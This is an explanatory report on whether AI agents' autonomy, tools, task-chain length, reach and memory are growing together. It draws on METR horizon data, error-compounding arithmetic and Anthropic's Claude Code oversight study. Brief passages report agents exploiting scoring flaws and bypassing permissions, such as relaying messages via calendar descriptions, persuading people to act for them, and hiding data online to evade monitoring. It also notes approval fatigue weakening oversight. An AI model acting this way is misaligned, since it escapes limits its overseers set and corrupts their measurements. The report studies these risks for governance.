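# Joint growth of autonomy, tool access, chain length, environmental reach and memory in AI agents

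## What are the five features, and who says they grow together?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to pursue a goal. It can open a web page, run a program, edit a file or send a payment, then choose its next action based on the result, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. Businesses have adopted agents quickly. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) cites figures from the accounting firm KPMG that put deployment among organisations at about 11% in the first quarter of 2025 and 42% in the third.

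Five features largely determine how much an agent can do without people: autonomy, tool access, chain length (how many dependent actions it takes in one task), environmental reach (how much it can change) and persistent memory (what it carries over from one session to the next). Some researchers hold that all five are growing at once, and that the combination raises problems of its own. The claim sounds plausible but is fairly hard to make precise, because "growing" might describe what the newest models can do, what their owners let them do, or what people use them for, and these can change at very different rates.

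### How an agent works

On its own, a language model only produces text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in ordinary software called a harness. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), the harness consists of the loop, the tools, the guardrails and the management of the model's context, which is the text available to it at any moment.

In a typical turn of the loop, the harness gives the model its instructions, the task and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use one of the tools, with its inputs. If the settings allow the request, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is done or a request for help from a person.

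Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) uses an expense claim as its worked example. The company's model, Claude, transcribes each receipt, picks out the amount and the vendor, assigns a category and submits the claim. If the employer's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may ask whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again. A fixed script would fail at that point if it had no rule for the case.

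Tools connect the model to everything outside it. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created and later donated to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. Memory is a separate, optional part. A model retains nothing between sessions unless the harness saves it and loads it again. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that developers sometimes add memory so that the model can draw on earlier interactions with a user.

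Permissions determine which requests go through. In Anthropic's products, a user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For example, a user might let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval for every invitation it sends.

### The five features in one invoice agent

An imaginary wholesaler receives a few hundred supplier invoices a month. At first it sets up a drafting agent, which reads each invoice and prepares a payment for a clerk to approve. A year later the firm turns it into a paying agent, which settles the invoices on its own, over many steps, using notes from earlier months. The drafting agent has the low setting of all five features, and the paying agent has the high one.

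Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person directing or approving it. The clerk approves everything the drafting agent produces, but nobody has to approve the paying agent's work, though a bookkeeper may check the ledger afterwards. IMDA describes an intermediate level in which a person approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. Autonomy therefore depends on permissions and habits as well as on skill.

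Tool access is the set of functions an agent can call. The drafting agent has two functions, which read the mailbox and write a draft in the accounting system. The paying agent also has bank transfers, the supplier database, outgoing email and a web browser. A count of tools can mislead, because some only read or analyse while others (action tools) change something outside the agent. A count can also understate what an agent can do if it operates a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Such an agent has in a sense one tool, but can do almost anything a person at the same desk could.

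Chain length is the number of dependent actions in a single task. The drafting agent might take three actions, reading the invoice, matching it to a purchase order and writing the draft. The paying agent might also check the delivery record, find the agreed price in a contract, write to the supplier about a discrepancy, read the answer, correct the ledger and then pay. If an agent handles three hundred invoices separately, it completes three hundred short chains rather than one long one, because the actions for one invoice don't depend on those for another.

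Environmental reach is how much an agent's actions can change in the digital or physical world, and how hard the changes are to undo. A clerk can delete a bad draft, but money sent to another company's account is much harder to get back. IMDA similarly contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation.

Persistent memory is information that an agent stores in one session and uses in later ones. The drafting agent starts fresh with each invoice, but the paying agent keeps notes, such as a supplier's new bank details or a late fee that a manager agreed to waive, and applies them months later.

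An agent can be high on one feature and low on another. IMDA illustrates this with two versions of a software engineering agent, one with more autonomy and the other with a larger "action-space", the range of actions that tools and permissions make available. The first can search and read any file on its own judgement but cannot write to any of them. The second can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step or under a fixed procedure.

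The features also overlap, which makes them harder to count. If the wholesaler gives its drafting agent a bank-transfer tool, tool access and environmental reach both increase, more or less by definition. If it drops the clerk's approval, autonomy increases and the chains probably get longer too, because nobody interrupts them. Some of the apparent joint growth may be a single change counted twice.

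### The claim that they grow together

Mohanty (2026) makes the claim most fully in *Governing AI Agents*, a working paper that the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published in March 2026. Mohanty, the lead writer of India's AI governance guidelines, lists five features: autonomy, tool use, multi-step action, influence and adaptability. Mohanty writes that they are developing "rapidly and in concert" and that the challenge for governance includes "what becomes possible as these capabilities compound."

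Four items on the list correspond closely to autonomy, tool access, chain length and environmental reach. The fifth, adaptability, is a looser idea, under which Mohanty includes persistent memory, longer context windows and continuous learning. The practitioners in the paper disagree about how much adaptability exists. One said that humans are still firmly in charge, choosing the data and defining the goals, while another said that agents already set their own goals and improve themselves. Mohanty's description of the trend mentions only memory becoming more persistent, which is a narrower claim and much easier to check.

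The paper draws on technical literature, government documents, Mohanty's policy experience and interviews with 15 named people at 11 organisations. Mohanty did not measure any of the features and gives no figure or citation for the claim that they are developing in concert. Ten of the interviewees work at Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce or Carver Agents. They probably see new agents earlier than almost anyone else, but most of them also work for companies that sell agents. It seems fair to treat the claim as informed testimony that the features are growing together, though it doesn't establish how fast. One researcher Mohanty cites considers environmental influence the main determinant of an agent's risk, and so would weight the five features very unevenly.

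Measurement is rare in this literature. Raji and Bashir reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers on agent governance and classed 15 as wholly or partly conceptual and only one as empirical.

Others had made similar claims earlier, usually about fewer features. In a 2023 OpenAI white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues broke "agenticness" into several dimensions and wrote that they expected progress along each. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) links expanding autonomy and memory to new vulnerabilities.

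In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) suggested a shared cause for the growth of several features. They predicted that training larger models on more data would be enough to produce systems that act in wider environments, over longer periods and with less human intervention, even without a major technical breakthrough. They also thought that agency could emerge from general improvements in capability without anyone designing it in.

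Chan and colleagues took two objections seriously: earlier forecasts of rapid AI progress had been too optimistic, and deployed systems often fail, which might put buyers off. They acknowledged the technical difficulties and said nobody could be certain of overcoming them. But they judged that hype, investment and the profits from automation would outweigh the failures. Adoption figures since then suggest they were right about deployment.

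The shared cause explains only some of the five features, though. Better models can plausibly carry out longer chains with less help, but somebody has to decide to give them a bank-transfer tool or a permanent notebook. Expecting all five to grow together therefore also assumes that people respond to more capable models by giving them more tools, reach and memory.

"In concert" is also ambiguous. It could mean that several features are growing across the industry, or that the same agents are gaining several features. If chat assistants gain memory while warehouse robots gain physical reach, only the first is true. Mohanty's wording fits either reading, but the difference matters for risk because the argument about compounding mostly depends on the second.

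### Other ways to divide up an agent

Mohanty's five features are one of several ways to describe what makes a system more of an agent. Chan and colleagues used four characteristics: underspecification (the system reaches a goal without instructions on how), directness of impact (no human stands between its actions and the world), goal-directedness and long-term planning. They wrote that these increase a system's agency "particularly in combination". Shavit and colleagues chose goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) has the most detailed scheme, which uses autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

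| Feature | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Directness of impact, underspecification | Independent execution | Autonomy |
| Tool access | Left out | Part of environmental complexity | Part of efficacy |
| Chain length | Long-term planning | Part of environmental complexity | Part of goal complexity |
| Environmental reach | Partly, under directness of impact | Left out | Efficacy |
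| Persistent memory | Left out | Left out | No dimension of its own; raises goal complexity |
| On the list but outside the five | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity, adaptability | Generality |

The matches are approximate. For instance, environmental complexity describes how complicated a setting the system can succeed in, not how much it can change there. An agent that plays every board game expertly scores high on environmental complexity but has almost no environmental reach.

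Autonomy and chain length appear in all three schemes in some form, but memory is not a dimension in any of them. Shavit and colleagues use "adaptability" to mean coping with novel circumstances, whereas Mohanty's adaptability includes remembering. In the white paper, storage across sessions comes up as a question about how monitoring could catch an agent that hides information on the internet and retrieves it in a future session, when the user assumes it has kept nothing from earlier sessions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observed in 2025 that memory lets an agent carry out sequences of actions that persist over time, and that its absence had severely limited many language models in pursuing long-term goals.

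Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, comes closest to treating memory as a separate feature. Bent adds "temporal coherence" as its own dimension and does not count a system as an agent if it keeps no state between interactions. The wholesaler's drafting agent, which starts afresh every time, might not qualify under that definition.

The choice of list affects what an observer would record. Suppose the wholesaler adds a notebook to its agent and changes nothing else. One feature on Mohanty's list would increase. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would count the notebook as an increase in goal complexity, and Chan and colleagues' four characteristics would reflect it only if it changed how the agent plans.

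### Agentic profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's main contribution is the agentic profile, which describes an agent by its level on each dimension in place of one overall score. Each dimension runs from 0 to 5. Level 3 autonomy, for example, means that a system performs most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions, and level 5 means that it needs no oversight at all. They scored four systems by judgement:

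| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo (self-driving car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A single ranking would hide most of these differences. Waymo's car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but is much narrower. AlphaGo is as autonomous as Claude but can affect nothing outside its game. Three of the four dimensions rise by one level between the two language models, both now long out of date. Joint growth would look roughly like this on such a scale, but two products scored by hand are not enough to establish a trend. The levels only give an order, so a step from 3 to 4 in autonomy may not equal the same step in efficacy, and an average across a row would mean little.

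The efficacy scale doesn't classify some software agents well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate efficacy by combining the size of an agent's impact with the type of environment it acts in, which can be simulated, mediated (the agent affects the real world only through people) or physical. The drafting agent fits the mediated type, since a clerk has to act on its drafts. The paying agent fits none of the types well, because it moves real money with no person in between but touches no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the scale is a heuristic and needs refinement.

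A profile belongs to a deployed system, so the same model can have one profile in a chat window and another when a developer connects it to a browser and a payment service. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore recommend regularly reassessing agents as people deploy them. They leave open when an upgraded agent should count as a different agent.

### What a model can do, may do and actually does

People who call agents "increasingly autonomous" often don't distinguish between ability, permission and use. Ability comes from a model's training and the harness and tools around it. Permission comes from settings that a developer, an employer or a user chooses. Use depends on trust, habit and cost.

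Suppose the wholesaler's model could settle a month of invoices without a mistake, but the finance director lets it only draft payments, and the clerk chooses to give it only the electricity bills. A benchmark would show a very capable agent, the settings page would show a restricted one, and the usage log would show very little activity. Each record would be accurate, but someone who read only one could be badly misled.

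*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a paper on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from the agent's capability and the environment it works in. It grades autonomy by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The wholesaler's clerk is an approver and the bookkeeper who checks the paying agent's ledger afterwards is an observer, but changing the user's role from one to the other doesn't require a new model.

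An agent's permissions can stop matching its abilities without anyone deciding that they should. A harness is built on its designers' assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and Anthropic points out that these become outdated as models improve. A limit that made sense for last year's model may needlessly restrict this year's. A loose setting that was harmless with a weak model can also stay in place for a strong one.

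Settings can also permit more than their owner intended. Mohanty gives the example of an agent without email access that discovers it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Shavit and colleagues suggested that an agent might persuade someone by email to take an action that the agent itself is not allowed to take. IMDA advises organisations to enforce approvals through system-level controls where they can, partly because a model may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its written instructions.

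Researchers can test an agent's ability by giving it a task and seeing how far it gets. Evidence of permission and use comes from settings and logs, most of which are held by the companies that run the agents.

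## How long a chain of actions can agents complete?

The main evidence on chain length comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests agents on tasks of varying length. It estimates each agent's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of early 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Both figures come from well-defined software tasks that a program can grade. In OpenAI's own research work, agents succeed on much shorter tasks.

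### How METR estimates a time horizon

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the test suite from 170 tasks to 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, times them on each task, and uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. An agent then gets the same instructions and attempts each task in six separate runs. Staff look for runs in which the agent exploited a scoring flaw, and they correct the results.

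METR then fits a logistic curve for each agent:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human in minutes, and a and b are the fitted numbers. The chance of success is 50% when the right-hand side equals zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. For instance, an agent with a = 4.2 and b = 0.7 has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes. The curve predicts 33% success on tasks twice that long and 80% on tasks of about 16 minutes.

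A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon also doesn't measure how long agents take to do a task, or how long people let them run. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, partly because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and look up less. METR doesn't report how many actions they take, so hours of horizon can't be converted directly into a number of steps.

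The horizon is still a reasonable proxy for chain length because METR excludes work that splits into independent pieces. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and the wholesaler's three hundred invoices are a similar case. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

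### The trend and its error bars

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster recently. Using the enlarged task suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Some of that speed-up depends on the choice of tasks, since the old suite gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods.

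| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

(GPT-5's figure is higher here than in the example above because METR re-estimated it on the enlarged suite.)

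*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) is the source of the Opus 4.6 figures. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours. Cotra didn't take that figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the model could already do most of them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

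If the 131-day doubling time continues from Opus 4.6, the best models would complete tasks as long as a 40-hour working week around the start of October 2026. The old suite could not have confirmed this extrapolation.

On 20 November, METR's researchers replaced that suite with a broader set of tests that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

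Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly found that the three measures on which progress had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics. The long horizons may therefore not carry over to work such as choosing a research direction.

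The human times are another weak point. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically has about four human attempts per task, and that for 29% of tasks it uses an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. The problem is worst for long tasks, as in January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

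Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length above that. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential trend, but their result suggests that some of the growth between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 was easier to achieve than the growth since then.

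*How to game the METR plot* points out that the older suite had very few tasks of two to four hours, mostly from cybersecurity contests, so a developer could lengthen its model's measured horizon by training on such contests. The enlarged suite reduces this problem, though it has only 31 long tasks.

### How errors compound

When METR introduced the measure in 2025, it observed that agents often seem to have the skill for each step of a task but struggle to string the steps together. This can happen because the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the task, then the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ.

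| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Half of chains fail by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The last column is ln(0.5) / ln(p). Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the achievable chain ten times longer. Raising the per-step success rate from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it lengthens the chain from 69 steps to 693.

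Multiplying the error rate by the number of steps overstates how often long chains fail. With an error rate of 1% per step, it gives a failure rate of 100% over 100 steps, but the true figure is 63%. Multiplying gives the average number of errors per chain, which is one, but some chains contain several errors and each chain can fail only once. About 37% of chains contain no errors, 37% contain exactly one and 26% contain two or more. Over 200 steps, multiplying gives an impossible 200%, while the true figure is 87%. It is accurate enough for short chains, giving 5% over five steps when the true figure is 4.9%.

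If the agent that pays the wholesaler's invoices takes nine actions per invoice, each with a 99% chance of being correct, it handles 91% of invoices correctly and gets about 26 out of 300 wrong.

The formula treats every mistake as final, but agents can often correct their mistakes. An agent that writes a faulty program can run it, read the error message and fix the fault. If it repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they matter, a 1% error rate per step behaves like 0.1%, and the chain length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693, even though the individual steps are no more reliable. The steps are then no longer independent, because the effect of an early mistake depends on whether a later step catches it, so the error rate per step is not enough to calculate the success rate of the whole chain.

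Dependence between steps can also make the outcome worse. If the paying agent misreads a currency in its first step, it may carry out the next eight correctly and still pay the wrong amount. Repair also requires a timely sign that something is wrong. Software tests provide one within seconds, but a supplier may not query a wrong payment for weeks.

### Is the risk of failure constant?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's data, measuring task length in minutes of human time instead of steps. Ord's model gives an agent a constant hazard rate, so its chance of failing in the next minute's worth of work is always the same. The chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon and works like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with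 a 50% chance of completing one task has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long.

The model also predicts horizons at stricter success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 10 minutes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, 99% reliability at a given task length would arrive about four years after 50% reliability. At the more recent pace of doubling every 131 days, the gap would be a little over two years.

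Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. People seemed to do better on long tasks. They completed about half of the tasks that were an hour and a half long. Under a constant hazard, that implies 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. People may repair more of their errors, or the difference may be a statistical illusion, because the human data mix people of different ability. Ord noted in a footnote that mixing easy and hard tasks could create the same illusion for agents.

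An agent's risk of failure per step can seem to fall over a long run even when it stays constant within each task. Suppose the risk is 0.1% per step for half of all tasks and 1.9% for the other half. Then 53% of runs succeed over 100 steps. If every task had the same constant risk, 28% would succeed over 200 steps, but 42% do, because the runs that survive the first 100 steps are mostly on the easier tasks.

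Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that later analyses fitted more flexible curves, in which a shape value below 1 means that the risk of failure falls over time. Hamilton (2026) found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis and concluded that agents' hazard rates decline as a task goes on.

Zhao shows that the curves can't support that conclusion either. If a horizon curve slopes gently enough, a suitable mix of easy and hard tasks could produce it whether the risk of failure within each task falls, stays constant or rises. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these cases, since nearly constant agreement between two runs suggests that most of the variation lies between tasks. Zhao reanalysed METR's data this way and found no sign of a falling risk, and for several of the strongest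 models the risk appeared to rise.

That reanalysis assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this by giving a small open model, Qwen3-8B, the same chains of simple arithmetic at two lengths, with each result feeding into the next calculation. In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task was 96 steps long. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in the first model and about half in the second, though they added only 144 tokens (word fragments) to the first model's input.

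The per-step success rate p can fall as the number of steps n grows, so a rate measured on short tasks may be too optimistic for long ones. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, the error rate fell back to about its short-task level. Splitting a long job at verified checkpoints might help agents in the same way. However, these were small models doing arithmetic without tools, and verified intermediate results are often hard to get.

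### The benchmark trend against real research work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks in its own laboratory that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

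Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had announced an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both statements can be true, because an agent can complete some tasks of several days and still fail at more than half of those that take an afternoon. GPT-5 similarly reliably completed some tasks and reliably failed others of the same length. But the 46% is a better guide to what a researcher can expect when handing over a typical task.

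Naam (2026) argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real horizons are far shorter than the famous charts imply. Naam converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR-style horizons at 80% success. For matched models, the converted horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, Naam gets 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and implies an internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI.

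Naam is right that a large gap exists. METR itself reports that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. It also expects horizons to differ greatly between fields.

The size of the gap is less certain. The 26.7-hour figure is converted from another index, and METR considered its own older suite unreliable for tasks that long. The factor of 133 also compares the best model from any company with OpenAI's internal results, so 33 is the fairer number. In addition, METR times people who are new to the task, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so a job that takes one of them two hours might take a METR contractor much longer.

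The choice of 80% success also matters. If the risk of failure were constant over time, an agent with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would complete only about 4% of three-hour tasks, since three hours is fifteen times as long and 0.8¹⁵ is 0.035. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks around that length. Their success evidently falls very slowly with length, which suggests that many failures on short tasks have other causes, such as missing context or a request that nobody could fulfil. Under a strict threshold, those failures produce a very short horizon. At 50% success, OpenAI's internal horizon is probably between two and three hours. The gap to the extrapolated 40-hour benchmark figure is then about fifteenfold, which is still large but far smaller than the 133-fold gap at 80%.

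Naam also holds that real capability is growing much more slowly than forecast, based on OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October. The figures for two-to-four-hour tasks are less clear. The success rate rose from 23% to 46% in seven months. If the hazard of failure is constant during a task, the 50% horizon doubled in about seven and a half months. If success instead follows a logistic curve with a typical slope for METR's data, it doubled in about four and a half months, close to METR's 131 days. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as they improved, in which case both estimates understate the growth.

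## How much do people let agents do unchecked?

An agent with a long time horizon can finish long tasks alone, but its user may still require it to ask before every command. In 2026, users of coding agents gave up much of this step-by-step approval, partly because Anthropic changed a default setting. It is harder to tell whether agents also run longer without anyone stepping in, because the published figures measure different things.

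### Autonomy as a setting

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can give the same model very different amounts of autonomy. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, from March 2026, says that the default at the time was to ask the user before writing any file or running any shell command. Users could also turn off all permission prompts. Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced that month, is a middle option in which software checks each action before it runs, instead of the user.

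*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, illustrates its five user roles with one request, to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent has the same model and tools in all five examples.

| User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on request. |
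| Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The user hands over the reading but keeps the data analysis. |
| Consultant | The agent leads, and asks which literature to explore further. The user can comment or pause it, but may not be able to take over. |
| Approver | The agent picks its own sources and data. It turns to the user only for things like a password or a sign-off on the report's format. |
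| Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

Microsoft Copilot fits the operator level, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* places OpenAI's Operator, despite its name, at the collaborator level. At the approver level, the agent already has a lot of freedom, because it asks the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. Claude Code's auto mode roughly matches this level, and its old default would rank lower. Turning off all of Claude Code's prompts comes close to the observer level, except that the user can still interrupt.

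*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels to rate the risk of agents that organisations build in-house. It traces the levels to an older ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for remote-controlled undersea work.

Other researchers use "autonomy" for an ability. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define it as the most complex task that an agent can complete end to end at an acceptable success rate:

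Autonomy = max {k | SR(k) ≥ H}

Here k is the number of distinct workflow steps in a task, SR(k) is the agent's success rate on k-step tasks, and H is a threshold such as 80%. One step might be adjusting the fonts on a slide, which can take several clicks. Even in software engineering, where agents do comparatively well, success rates fell sharply as the number of steps rose.

An agent can become more autonomous under one definition but not the other. If the wholesaler stops requiring the clerk's approval, its invoice agent becomes more autonomous only under Feng and colleagues' definition. If the wholesaler keeps the approval requirement but installs a better model, the agent becomes more autonomous only under Wang and colleagues' definition, which is closer to a measure of chain length.

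Autonomy is hard to separate from ability in testing. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that evaluators add human help until an agent passes a set of tasks, then assign a level based on how much help it needed. This method largely tests ability and can't show how much help the agent's users actually give.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents on Claude. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but on the API it could see only individual tool calls, which it could not reliably link into sessions. Most of the supervision results therefore come from Claude Code, which people overwhelmingly use for programming. For privacy reasons, Claude classified the transcripts, and the researchers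 could not read them to check the classifications.

The study mainly measures autonomy by how long a turn lasts, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. The growth was in the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds.

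| Measure | Comparison | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9th percentile turn | Late September 2025 to early January 2026 | under 25 minutes | over 45 minutes |
| Sessions with full auto-approval | New users to users with 750 sessions | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | New users to experienced users | 5% | about 9% |
| Human interventions per session | Anthropic's own staff, August to December 2025 | 5.4 | 3.3 |

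The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Turn length is a rough proxy for autonomy, since a faster model shortens turns and a harder task lengthens them even if supervision stays the same.

The figures on auto-approval and interruptions compare users with different amounts of experience, so they don't show a trend over time. Anthropic thinks users gradually come to trust the agent, which is plausible. But people who don't like the product probably never reach 750 sessions, so part of the difference may come from who stays. Anthropic also acknowledges that some new users may not have got around to changing the default.

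Anthropic's staff intervened less often per session over time, while users in general interrupt more often per turn as they gain experience. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because one is measured per session and the other per turn. Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks also doubled while their interventions were falling, so it may have needed less help.

Claude also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. About 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. People interrupted mostly to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement. That is an upper bound, since Claude sometimes detected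 human involvement where there was none.

### Is supervision weakening or moving?

In Anthropic's interpretation, users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, oversight doesn't require approving every step, but users must be able to intervene when it matters.

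The more pessimistic interpretation is that people have stopped checking. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and concludes that human approval is not working as a meaningful safety check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, meaning that after clicking "approve" many times, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

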